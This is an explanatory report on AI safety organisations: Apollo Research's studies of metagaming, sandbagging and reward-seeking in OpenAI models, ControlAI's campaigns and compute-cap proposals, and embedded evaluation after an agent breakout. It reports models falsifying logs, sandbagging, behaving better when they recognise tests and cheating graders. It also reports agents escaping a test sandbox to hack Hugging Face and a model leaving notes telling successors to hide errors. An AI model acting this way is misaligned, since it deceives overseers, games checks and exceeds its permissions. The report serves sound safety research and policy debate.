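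| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging without a goal | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, which gave the model an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the log test meant that o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped putting its metagaming into words. They also found metagaming in real use, where manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding assistant and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

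A second joint paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tried to measure the tendency without relying on what a model writes. It studied whether models do what they believe the grader rewards, even when their developers want something else. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's responses during training. If it rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues only a high score will behave the same as one that follows their intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to change what the model believed about the grader.

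They did this by training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another on documents in which these preferences were reversed. The team did not put these claims in the prompt, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised them as a test. Every set of documents described both preferences because, in early experiments with only one, models tended to assume that everyone else shared it.

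Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task. At a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke the promise in 87 per cent of runs, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

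For their coding tests, Højmark and colleagues measured such differences in log-odds, because a rate that starts close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. If R is the rate of some behaviour, the gap is

Δ = logit R(grader favours it, developer opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes it, developer favours it)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and zero means that swapping the two preferences makes no difference. Applied to the broken promises, the formula gives about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one.

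The coding tests used harmless questions of style where no answer was better than another, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law as training went on. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The team had first checked the method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

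This approach also improves on Apollo's earlier answer to the objection about intention. Højmark and colleagues define reward seeking by how far a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, so they don't have to decide what the model wants or trust its account of itself. They must still assume that training on documents changes something like a belief, and they could not rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side.

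The late checkpoint had received no safety training, so the 87 per cent promise-breaking rate is not an estimate for the o3 that OpenAI released. That checkpoint also broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. Some models recognised this test too. When GPT-5.5 had to choose between the grader's preferred coding style and the users', it treated the contrast itself as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

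## ControlAI's first campaigns and its policy plan, 2023 and 2024

While Apollo was studying how far tests for deception can be trusted, ControlAI was campaigning against letting tests decide whether AI companies may keep building larger models. Between October 2023 and June 2024 it ran three short campaigns, on the Bletchley Park summit, the European Union's AI Act and deepfakes. ControlAI claims victory in the first two, but there is little evidence that it caused either outcome. Its policy plan, which began with MAGIC and the cap on computing power, lasted longer than these campaigns.

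### The Bletchley campaign

ControlAI wanted the governments at the summit not to endorse responsible scaling policies. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* calls these policies "ostensibly cautious" and argues that they would let companies build ever more powerful models without limits.

The campaign relied on publicity. ControlAI rented a truck that circled Parliament Square showing a video. In it, Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll, in which 60 per cent of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to Campaign for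 AI Safety (2023), another group campaigning in London at the time.

At first ControlAI did not say who was behind any of this. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, objected in a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Leahy and Alfour. He thought people should know who is trying to change policy, especially when a campaign attacks individuals, and saw the video as an attack on Christiano. Others disagreed. One defended anonymous political speech, and another thought the truck was fairly decent advocacy that quoted both men accurately. Within days, ControlAI's website named Miotti as director and disclosed that he also worked at Conjecture. Neyman later added that the Guardian had confirmed that Leahy was one of the people responsible.

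Leahy was also one of about 100 people invited to the summit. In *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (2023), by Stacey and Milmo, he accused powerful technology companies of trying to "capture" the meeting. He expected governments to agree to regulation that would leave the companies almost unchecked.

ControlAI later claimed four achievements: AI became front-page news in Britain; the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk; Sunak refused to use the term "responsible scaling" when a questioner pressed him; and the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies. The communiqué did avoid the term, but it encouraged companies to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, and such plans make up much of a scaling policy.

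The policies did well at Bletchley. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the UK Summit* that the organisers had pushed the major AI companies to publish safety policies, and that the biggest ones all did, "even Meta". He also thought the declaration neglected existential risk and that Sunak's language was weaker than before. Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Sunak expected the agreements to "tip the balance in favor of humanity". On the scale Miotti had set out in advance, the result was closest to "insufficient", because governments relied on voluntary measures and agreed no limit on scaling.

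It is also hard to separate ControlAI's influence from that of others. PauseAI (2023) held a protest at Bletchley on the summit's opening day, and Campaign for AI Safety had put up billboards. The organisers had chosen to focus on the most advanced AI and its extreme risks before ControlAI took any action, and Miotti praised that choice in his paper. ControlAI may have helped to keep a phrase out of a document, but its account cites no official or negotiator who says so.

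### The argument over responsible scaling policies

Miotti had argued that scaling policies put the burden of proof on the wrong side and that nobody could enforce them. Leahy and Alfour wrote that all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, and that without a stop there was more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone would die. They accused many people in AI safety of believing this too but misleading the public by giving more prominence to other beliefs. They thought scaling policies made this worse by giving companies a respectable alternative to stopping. ARC had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Miotti recalled in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026) that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had described a pause as the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position".

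Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He agreed that the risk was very large, and that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce it more than even very good scaling policies would. But he didn't want a pause to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he argued that even an early policy like Anthropic's helps, because it makes work on safeguards urgent and makes a pause more likely if the safeguards aren't ready in time. He added that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

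Christiano also estimated that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe, giving developers time to add protection or stop. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the tenfold figure "wild", arguing that much of the risk depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no company policy can change.

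Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He welcomed campaigning for a pause but thought the campaigners had no coherent policy, whereas a scaling policy specified when a company would have to stop. Holden Karnofsky had also been promoting the policies. In *We're not ready* he wrote that advanced AI would pose enormous risks, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

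Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, made a more technical objection. He pointed out that a pause in scaling is different from a pause in AI progress. If companies stop training larger models while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms, the means to build a much more powerful system accumulate, and someone can use them all at once when the pause ends. Greenblatt thought a sufficient pause would mean asking chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He also disputed that most of the people Leahy and Alfour attacked secretly agreed with them. He wrote that many of these people thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent, and that he thought good scaling policies could bring it below 5 per cent if a regulator required them.

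Joe Collman replied by asking why anyone should expect such a policy to trigger a pause. He argued that without objective tests that every company had accepted, a company could always say that the danger was only fairly high and that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Two later developments support his argument. Apollo found that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them, so the warning signs that Christiano counted on may not appear. Critics have also accused Anthropic of quietly removing commitments from its policy, including one to plan for pauses.

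The two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggested. Christiano wanted regulation, and Miotti's plan allowed some companies to continue if they could show that their systems were safe. They disagreed about whether voluntary policies would lead to laws or replace them. The policies made it easier for companies to look responsible, but ControlAI's campaign also depended on what cautious insiders said. One commenter reminded Leahy and Alfour that they constantly quoted AI executives on the danger of extinction, and would have found campaigning much harder if those executives had dismissed it as science fiction.

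### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other companies can build products on, such as those behind ChatGPT. In November 2023 the EU was close to agreeing its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, but negotiations stalled on 10 November. According to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, after lobbying by European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Business groups supported lighter rules and warned that strict ones could kill start-ups or drive them out of Europe, according to Reuters' *Businesses, tech groups warn EU against over-regulating AI foundation models* (2023).

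ControlAI demanded that the EU AI Act cover foundation models. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that an exemption would have left the most powerful and least predictable systems unregulated, and would have shifted the burden onto small businesses by making them liable for harm caused by models they had not built. The argument about small businesses has nothing to do with extinction, and it was a sensible one to use on governments worried about start-ups.

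The negotiators reached a deal in early December, and the European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024. The Act sets basic duties for developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes to pose a systemic risk. ControlAI got what it asked for, though this threshold is ten times the cap in *Taking control* and triggers duties such as testing and reporting, not a ban.

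ControlAI's claim to have "defeated" the exemption is too strong. It was probably a small part of a large coalition that won. Its account mentions drawing media and public attention to the issue but no meeting, amendment or negotiator. Davies (2023) reported for Euronews that experts had signed an open letter against leaving regulation to the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* disputed the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model, noting that companies such as OpenAI already charge for access. Most importantly, the European Parliament had included foundation models in its negotiating position in June, months before ControlAI existed.

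### Deepfakes and the charge of conflation

From December 2023 to June 2024 ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate real people. It wanted governments to hold responsible both the people who misuse deepfakes and the companies whose tools produce them. On its campaign page, it warned that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake from one photograph or a ten-second voice recording, and that people used deepfakes for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. A separate report set out the policy.

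In April 2024 the British government announced that it would make it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent, but the bill fell when Sunak called an election. The law was already moving in this direction before ControlAI took up the subject, since the Online Safety Act of 2023 had outlawed sharing such images. The timing is still consistent with ControlAI's campaign having influenced the announcement. The announced offence did not cover the companies that supply the tools, although covering them was the more ambitious part of ControlAI's demand.

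The campaign damaged ControlAI's reputation among some people who shared its fear of extinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in early 2026 that it had exaggerated the harm from deepfakes with cherry-picked statistics. He guessed that ControlAI was using deepfakes in bad faith as a pretext for slowing AI down. Alfour replied that the harms were real, that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent whatever they think about extinction, and that Habryka had judged a page written for the public without engaging with the report behind it. He asked Habryka to say exactly how large ControlAI had made the problem seem.

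A broader charge on LessWrong was that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had strategically conflated extinction risk with other harms. Miotti answered with a list of dated public statements, from a 2023 article in TIME to parliamentary testimony in Canada and television interviews in 2026. He argued that ControlAI could hardly be hiding its concern about extinction risk, which was named on its homepage and in campaigns that more than 130 lawmakers had backed. He also complained that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years, and asked for specific examples with sources.

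Miotti's list shows that ControlAI's leaders did not conceal their fear of extinction. It doesn't rebut the complaint about deepfakes, because an organisation can be open about its main concern and still campaign on a different harm for tactical reasons. The list also has no examples between October 2023 and October 2024, and the whole deepfake campaign took place in that gap. The gap proves little, because he offered these as only a few examples, but it means that none of them covers the campaign that best supports the critics' complaint.

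Alfour wrote that ControlAI had begun with short-lived campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", and had talked about extinction along with many other things. This suggests that campaigning on deepfakes was partly a way to establish a new organisation. It is not evidence that ControlAI lied about deepfakes, and Habryka's claim of bad faith remains a guess about motives.

ControlAI has since abandoned the approach. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Alfour criticised policy groups for worrying too much about respectability when most politicians had never heard of the extinction risk. In their 2026 funding plan, first published as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, Alfour, Miotti and Amadori wrote that ControlAI now talks only about extinction from superintelligence, because a vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws and is sometimes harmful. By that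 standard, the deepfake campaign was a mistake even if all its claims were accurate.

### MAGIC and the cap on computing power

While it was running these campaigns, ControlAI had already set out a far more radical policy. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued that it is too late to audit an advanced AI system once someone has built it, because its abilities might grow rapidly during training. They wanted AGI to be controlled before anyone builds it, as new biological weapons are. Someone would have to supervise the training and be able to stop it, and they concluded that MAGIC should have a monopoly on advanced AI. Their argument directly challenges Apollo's original plan, in which auditors examine models that companies have already trained.

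The monopoly would also remove commercial pressure. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that safer designs, such as Conjecture's cognitive emulation, cannot compete with ordinary networks that have more computing power. Without competitors, MAGIC could start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

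MAGIC would have strict secrecy rules because of a concern shared with Conjecture, that a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller network could also make the largest networks much more powerful. It would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. Scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a neutral location such as Singapore. They admitted that centralisation could slow safety research, and considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

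To ban advanced training, governments need to decide in advance which training runs count as advanced. The proposal uses compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training data, this gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ is therefore about three times the compute used for GPT-3. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, or twenty times the cap, so the rule would have stopped companies from training another model like one that was already on sale.

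*Taking control* divides AI development into three tiers:

| Compute used in training | What a developer may do | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Below the danger threshold | Carry on as usual | MAGIC does not intervene |
| Between the danger threshold and 10²⁴ operations | Train the model only after giving evidence that it is safe | A national or international regulator certified by MAGIC |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Nothing, outside MAGIC | MAGIC |

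The top tier blocks the most obvious route to superintelligence, making models ever larger. The middle tier is for systems that might become dangerous below the cap, but Miotti gave no number for the danger threshold. He also reversed the risks of a low and a high cap, writing that a low cap could let others develop AGI outside MAGIC and a high one would delay safe work, when a low cap forbids more.

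In the middle tier, a developer might have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Miotti took the idea from nuclear safety, where regulators set a maximum acceptable risk and operators have to show that they stay below it. Nuclear engineers have long experience with how reactors fail, but he conceded that AI experts do not know how to show that a powerful system is safe. Until they do, an honest regulator would have to refuse nearly every application in the middle tier, in effect banning those systems too.

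Governments would also build what Miotti called a "kill switch". Officials would monitor large data centres, keep a direct line to the companies, and have the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills, such as working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan, because a single country could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

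Miotti's timetable was very optimistic. It called for the United States or Britain to impose a national cap first and draft a treaty. Another summit would consider the treaty six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. By November 2024, no country had adopted even a national cap.

### A Narrow Path and The Compendium

Miotti published a fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, a podcast interview, describes its three phases as Safety, Stability and Flourishing. The Safety phase would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It no longer relies on compute alone, and adds restrictions on what AI systems may be able to do:

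- **No AI systems that improve AI systems.** This is meant to prevent a feedback loop in which each generation builds a better one faster than people can check the results.
- **No systems that can break out of their environment.** A model that could hack other computers or copy itself onto them might survive an attempt to shut it down.
- **No unbounded systems.** Developers would have to justify in advance what a system will be unable to do, so that dangerous abilities do not emerge by surprise.
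- **A limit on general intelligence.** Developers would need licences for large training runs, and the regulator would use compute as one measure of how capable a model is likely to become.

The third restriction brings back the idea behind cognitive emulation. The others cover gaps in the 2023 proposal, since a model trained below the cap might still help design its successor or escape from its developers' control.

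In the Stability phase, a treaty and new international institutions would keep rivalry between states from undoing these national laws. The Flourishing phase shows that Miotti did not want to stop AI forever. People would develop a "science and metrology of intelligence", with reliable ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make systems safe by design. They could then build transformative AI under human control. One difficulty is that a regulator would need good measurements of intelligence to enforce a limit on it in the first phase, but under the plan that science would mature in the last.

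*The Compendium*, also from October 2024, made an argument missing from ControlAI's policy papers. Leahy, Alfour and Miotti wrote it with Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi. In more than 100 pages, they explained where the danger of extinction comes from and why they thought existing safety work would not prevent it. They also examined the motives of the people racing to build AGI. ControlAI and Conjecture still worked closely together, as the list of authors shows, and in November 2024 Leahy described ControlAI as Conjecture's "sister org".

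### Enforcement and verification

Compute is practical to regulate because few companies have enough of the necessary chips, as Miotti had pointed out. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips for a leading model. Most AI companies rented computing power from cloud providers, which already tracked how much each customer used. A government could therefore enforce a cap at home by giving orders to a few firms.

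Compute may not continue to indicate what a model can do. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute, and they proposed to keep lowering the cap in response. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁴. To hold ability constant, MAGIC would have to cut the cap to 1.25 × 10²³, well below what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The ban would then affect many more companies and universities, and Miotti could no longer promise that nearly everyone else would be unaffected.

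A cap on training also doesn't cover improvements made afterwards. OpenAI's o1, released a month before *A Narrow Path*, did better on hard problems when it used more computing power to reason before answering. The newer plan's restrictions on abilities deal with this better in principle, but they would be harder to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but to enforce a ban on AI that improves AI, they would need to know what a company's engineers are using their models for. Such a ban would also now forbid work that, as Miotti pointed out in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI openly describe as a goal.

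Verification between states is harder still, because a government that suspects cheating cannot simply order a foreign cloud provider to hand over its records. MAGIC's members would check each other's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside. These export controls would put pressure on countries that buy their chips abroad, but much less on a country that could make its own. In June 2026, Futurism reported, Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic had a commercial interest in the subject, but the comparison is reasonable, because a missile silo has one purpose, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers.

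Opponents of a pause often say that it would just move the work to countries that refuse to join. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* replied that this assumes, without argument, that international arms control is impossible even for a threat to human existence. That is a fair reply to anyone who rules out a treaty from the start. But supporters still have to explain why states would sign one, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly left the political feasibility of a moratorium aside. They offered smaller countries a share in MAGIC's scientific discoveries and a say over a technology they could not develop alone, while the United States and China would have to give up much more.

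In its 2026 funding plan, ControlAI acknowledged more frankly that a ban would significantly slow progress in general-purpose AI and mean giving up economic and military advantages. One reader thought a ban would have to be "US-led or bust" and doubted that Washington would follow an example set by Britain, Canada or the EU. ControlAI replied that two or three highly motivated middle powers could start the process and build popular support for it, even if the United States later took over the negotiations.

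## Apollo as a company and as an evaluator inside OpenAI, 2026

In January 2026 Apollo Research became a company with investors and a product to sell, which brought it money but also a conflict of interest. In November it announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them. The arrangement lets Apollo study models still in training, but OpenAI decides much of what Apollo may see and publish.

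### From charity project to company

In 2023, Apollo's founders said they would turn their charity-sponsored project into a public benefit corporation only if donations fell short and they found a product that improved safety. By late 2024, the first condition was partly met. Apollo Research (2024) reported in December that it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and that its leaders spent a lot of their time raising money.

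Apollo Research (2026) announced the change on 20 January. It gave growth as the reason and did not mention a shortage of donations. AI companies wanted more of its tests and research, and it thought a non-profit would struggle to keep up. It also thought safety tools lagged so far behind the models that only a much larger organisation could respond adequately. It expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it.

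The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. Nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not say how much it raised, but said that investors had offered more than it was seeking.

The non-profit owned valuable research and software, and transferring these to the new company for free would have given charitable assets to private investors. An outside firm therefore valued the intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. The non-profit was to spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example by building up the field of evaluations. Apollo said it had always told foundations that it might become a company, and its 2023 launch announcement supports this.

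A separate team builds the product, Watcher, which monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision). Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* compares it to the software that companies use to manage employees' phones and laptops. Watcher treats every agent as untrusted, applies the same rules to agents across a customer's organisation, and shows security staff what each agent is doing in real time. Apollo chose problems whose solutions it expected to work for much more capable systems too. Watcher might also help with an old weakness in Apollo's research, its reliance on artificial scenarios, because it observes agents doing real work, but that depends on what customers let Apollo learn from their data.

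The company also opened an office in San Francisco. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that another would open in Washington in June to advise on what scheming and the internal use of AI models mean for government purchasing and national security.

### The conflict of interest

Apollo planned to sell its monitoring tools first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which include the companies whose models it tests. An evaluator that hopes to sell software to OpenAI has a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, even if nobody asks it to. Apollo's founders made much the same point in 2023.

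Other evaluators share the worry. A group of them published an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They argued that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works within an AI company during training and internal use, should have no other significant business with that company. The article applied this standard to the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator although the two already ran a joint business group. The same standard would rule Apollo out at any company that bought Watcher on a large scale.

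Apollo's main safeguard is reserving the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The board had three seats in January, and mission directors would hold a third of the votes with three seats or six. They could be outvoted on any decision unless their special mandate includes a veto, and Apollo described the mandate only in general terms.

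Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, took the first of these seats. He has publicly criticised OpenAI since he left, so he is unlikely to be lenient towards it. He is less of an outsider to Apollo, because he co-wrote a paper on scheming with Hobbhahn and other Apollo staff in 2024. Still, the arrangement gives an outsider more say than any outsider had at Conjecture, where Leahy originally held the only board seat.

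Apollo also separated its product team from research, and said that philanthropy would continue to fund its governance work and part of its research. This makes it harder for sales targets to influence test results directly. But both teams still answer to the chief executive, Hobbhahn. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists him under both leadership and "Monitoring & Product", while Meinke heads the science team. If a harsh report threatened a large sale, Hobbhahn would be responsible for both the report and the sale.

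### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code and AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents were involved, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

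Apollo used the incident to argue for embedded evaluators. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before its public release, but these agents attacked much earlier in development. Apollo's essay *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore concluded that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack. The essay gave three general reasons to start testing earlier. A model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, a finished model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

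The point about timing is correct. It is close to the argument behind ControlAI's MAGIC proposal, although Apollo wanted outsiders present during training, not an international institution to take it over. Apollo stood to benefit from its own conclusion because it was already preparing to offer this service.

It is less certain that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think one would have. But Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were behaving in "rogue" ways and letting them work on their own for weeks beforehand, in a letter quoted by Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. If he is right, OpenAI had some of the evidence and did not act on it. An evaluator could have noticed the same signs and warned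 OpenAI, but would have needed someone there to act on the warning, or the freedom to tell someone outside.

### Hobbhahn's testimony

Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate on misaligned AI, presumably at the 30 September hearing on attacks by AI agents held by a Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley. Apollo published its account the next day. According to the summary in *About Apollo*, Hobbhahn warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and proposed steps to take before models learn to hide their deception. Apollo's joint studies with OpenAI had found that models increasingly recognised tests and that parts of their written reasoning were unreadable, which supported the warning.

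Other participants at the September hearing wanted different remedies. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Painter asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards, while Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their agents do. Altman had declined to appear, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

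Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's new safety accord with AI companies because the companies could stop feeling "morally bound" by it. His objection also applies to embedded evaluation, which exists only because companies have agreed to it. Because a company can remove an embedded evaluator, the evaluator has less power than a regulator or a court, however much access it has.

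### Four claims about subversion

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) sketched how a developer might make one for scheming. The developer could argue that its model is unable to scheme, that the model could not do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would hold even if the model schemed. A month later, several models schemed in Apollo's tests, which made the first argument much harder to use.

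Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) shifted the focus from models' abilities to their behaviour, examining whether they ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Apollo called this "subversion", a narrower term than scheming. There was already a possible example. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

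Apollo argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence if it is to continue safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led to subversion.

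Training can reward subversion by accident. Suppose that agents that switch off a monitor finish more tasks and score 0.9 on average, while agents that leave it on score 0.6. Reinforcement learning will then strengthen the habit of switching it off. Even if tests of the finished model find no problem, an assessor checking for this needs the training tasks, the model's attempts at them, the scores, and intermediate versions of the model that show when a behaviour appeared.

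An experiment at Anthropic shows why it helps assessors to see a model's training tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated in dozens of ways, including in a reconstruction of the conditions before the Hugging Face attack. But it did no worse than the normal model on ordinary alignment tests. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see. An assessor who ran only the usual tests would probably have passed it, but one who had seen the training tasks would have known to add a grader.

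The claim about evaluations is cautious because tests can only "suggest" that a tendency is absent, and evaluation awareness weakens even that evidence. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had asked for access to models' internals to address this problem. Its founders had expected in 2023 to need interpretability for this purpose, but by 2026 their interpretability researchers had moved to Goodfire.

Assessing internal use requires different evidence: records of what agents did at the company, the behaviour its monitors flagged, and the places the monitors did not cover. Even with this evidence, a sample cannot prove that subversion never happens. If the true rate of subversion is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. An assessor who reads 10,000 sessions and finds nothing can therefore be 95 per cent confident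 only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300 attempts in a million sessions, or 600 if the assessor recognises only half of the attempts in the sample.

Claims about internal use therefore depend heavily on detecting subversive reasoning. An assessor can test a monitor by planting examples of such reasoning among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor catches. The planted examples have to resemble what a real model would write, which is difficult if models develop private vocabularies or stop writing down important parts of their reasoning. The claims also fail if a developer has trained its model, even unintentionally, to keep subversive reasoning out of what it writes without changing how it acts.

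Outside assessors have some advantages in checking this, although a developer will always know its own training better. Apollo Research argues that an independent assessor can examine secret material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without exposing its methods. Recognising early signs of scheming also takes skills that building a product doesn't require, and an assessor can use them at several companies. Apollo concedes that this works only if such assessments become normal practice, rather than something one cooperative developer chooses to allow.

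The four claims leave out other ways a model can do harm. An agent that openly deleted a customer's data would not violate any of them if it didn't interfere with its developer's controls. The Hugging Face agents escaped from their test environment, so an assessor might count their behaviour as subversion, but the damage to another company would not count as subversion by itself.

### The terms of the OpenAI pilot

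On 16 November 2026 OpenAI said it had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, another group that studies AI systems. It was under some pressure to do so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week over what the attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, under which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls.

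Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims. This is a long assignment, since outside evaluators have had anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days with a model before its release. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewarded subversion and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions the team could not answer.

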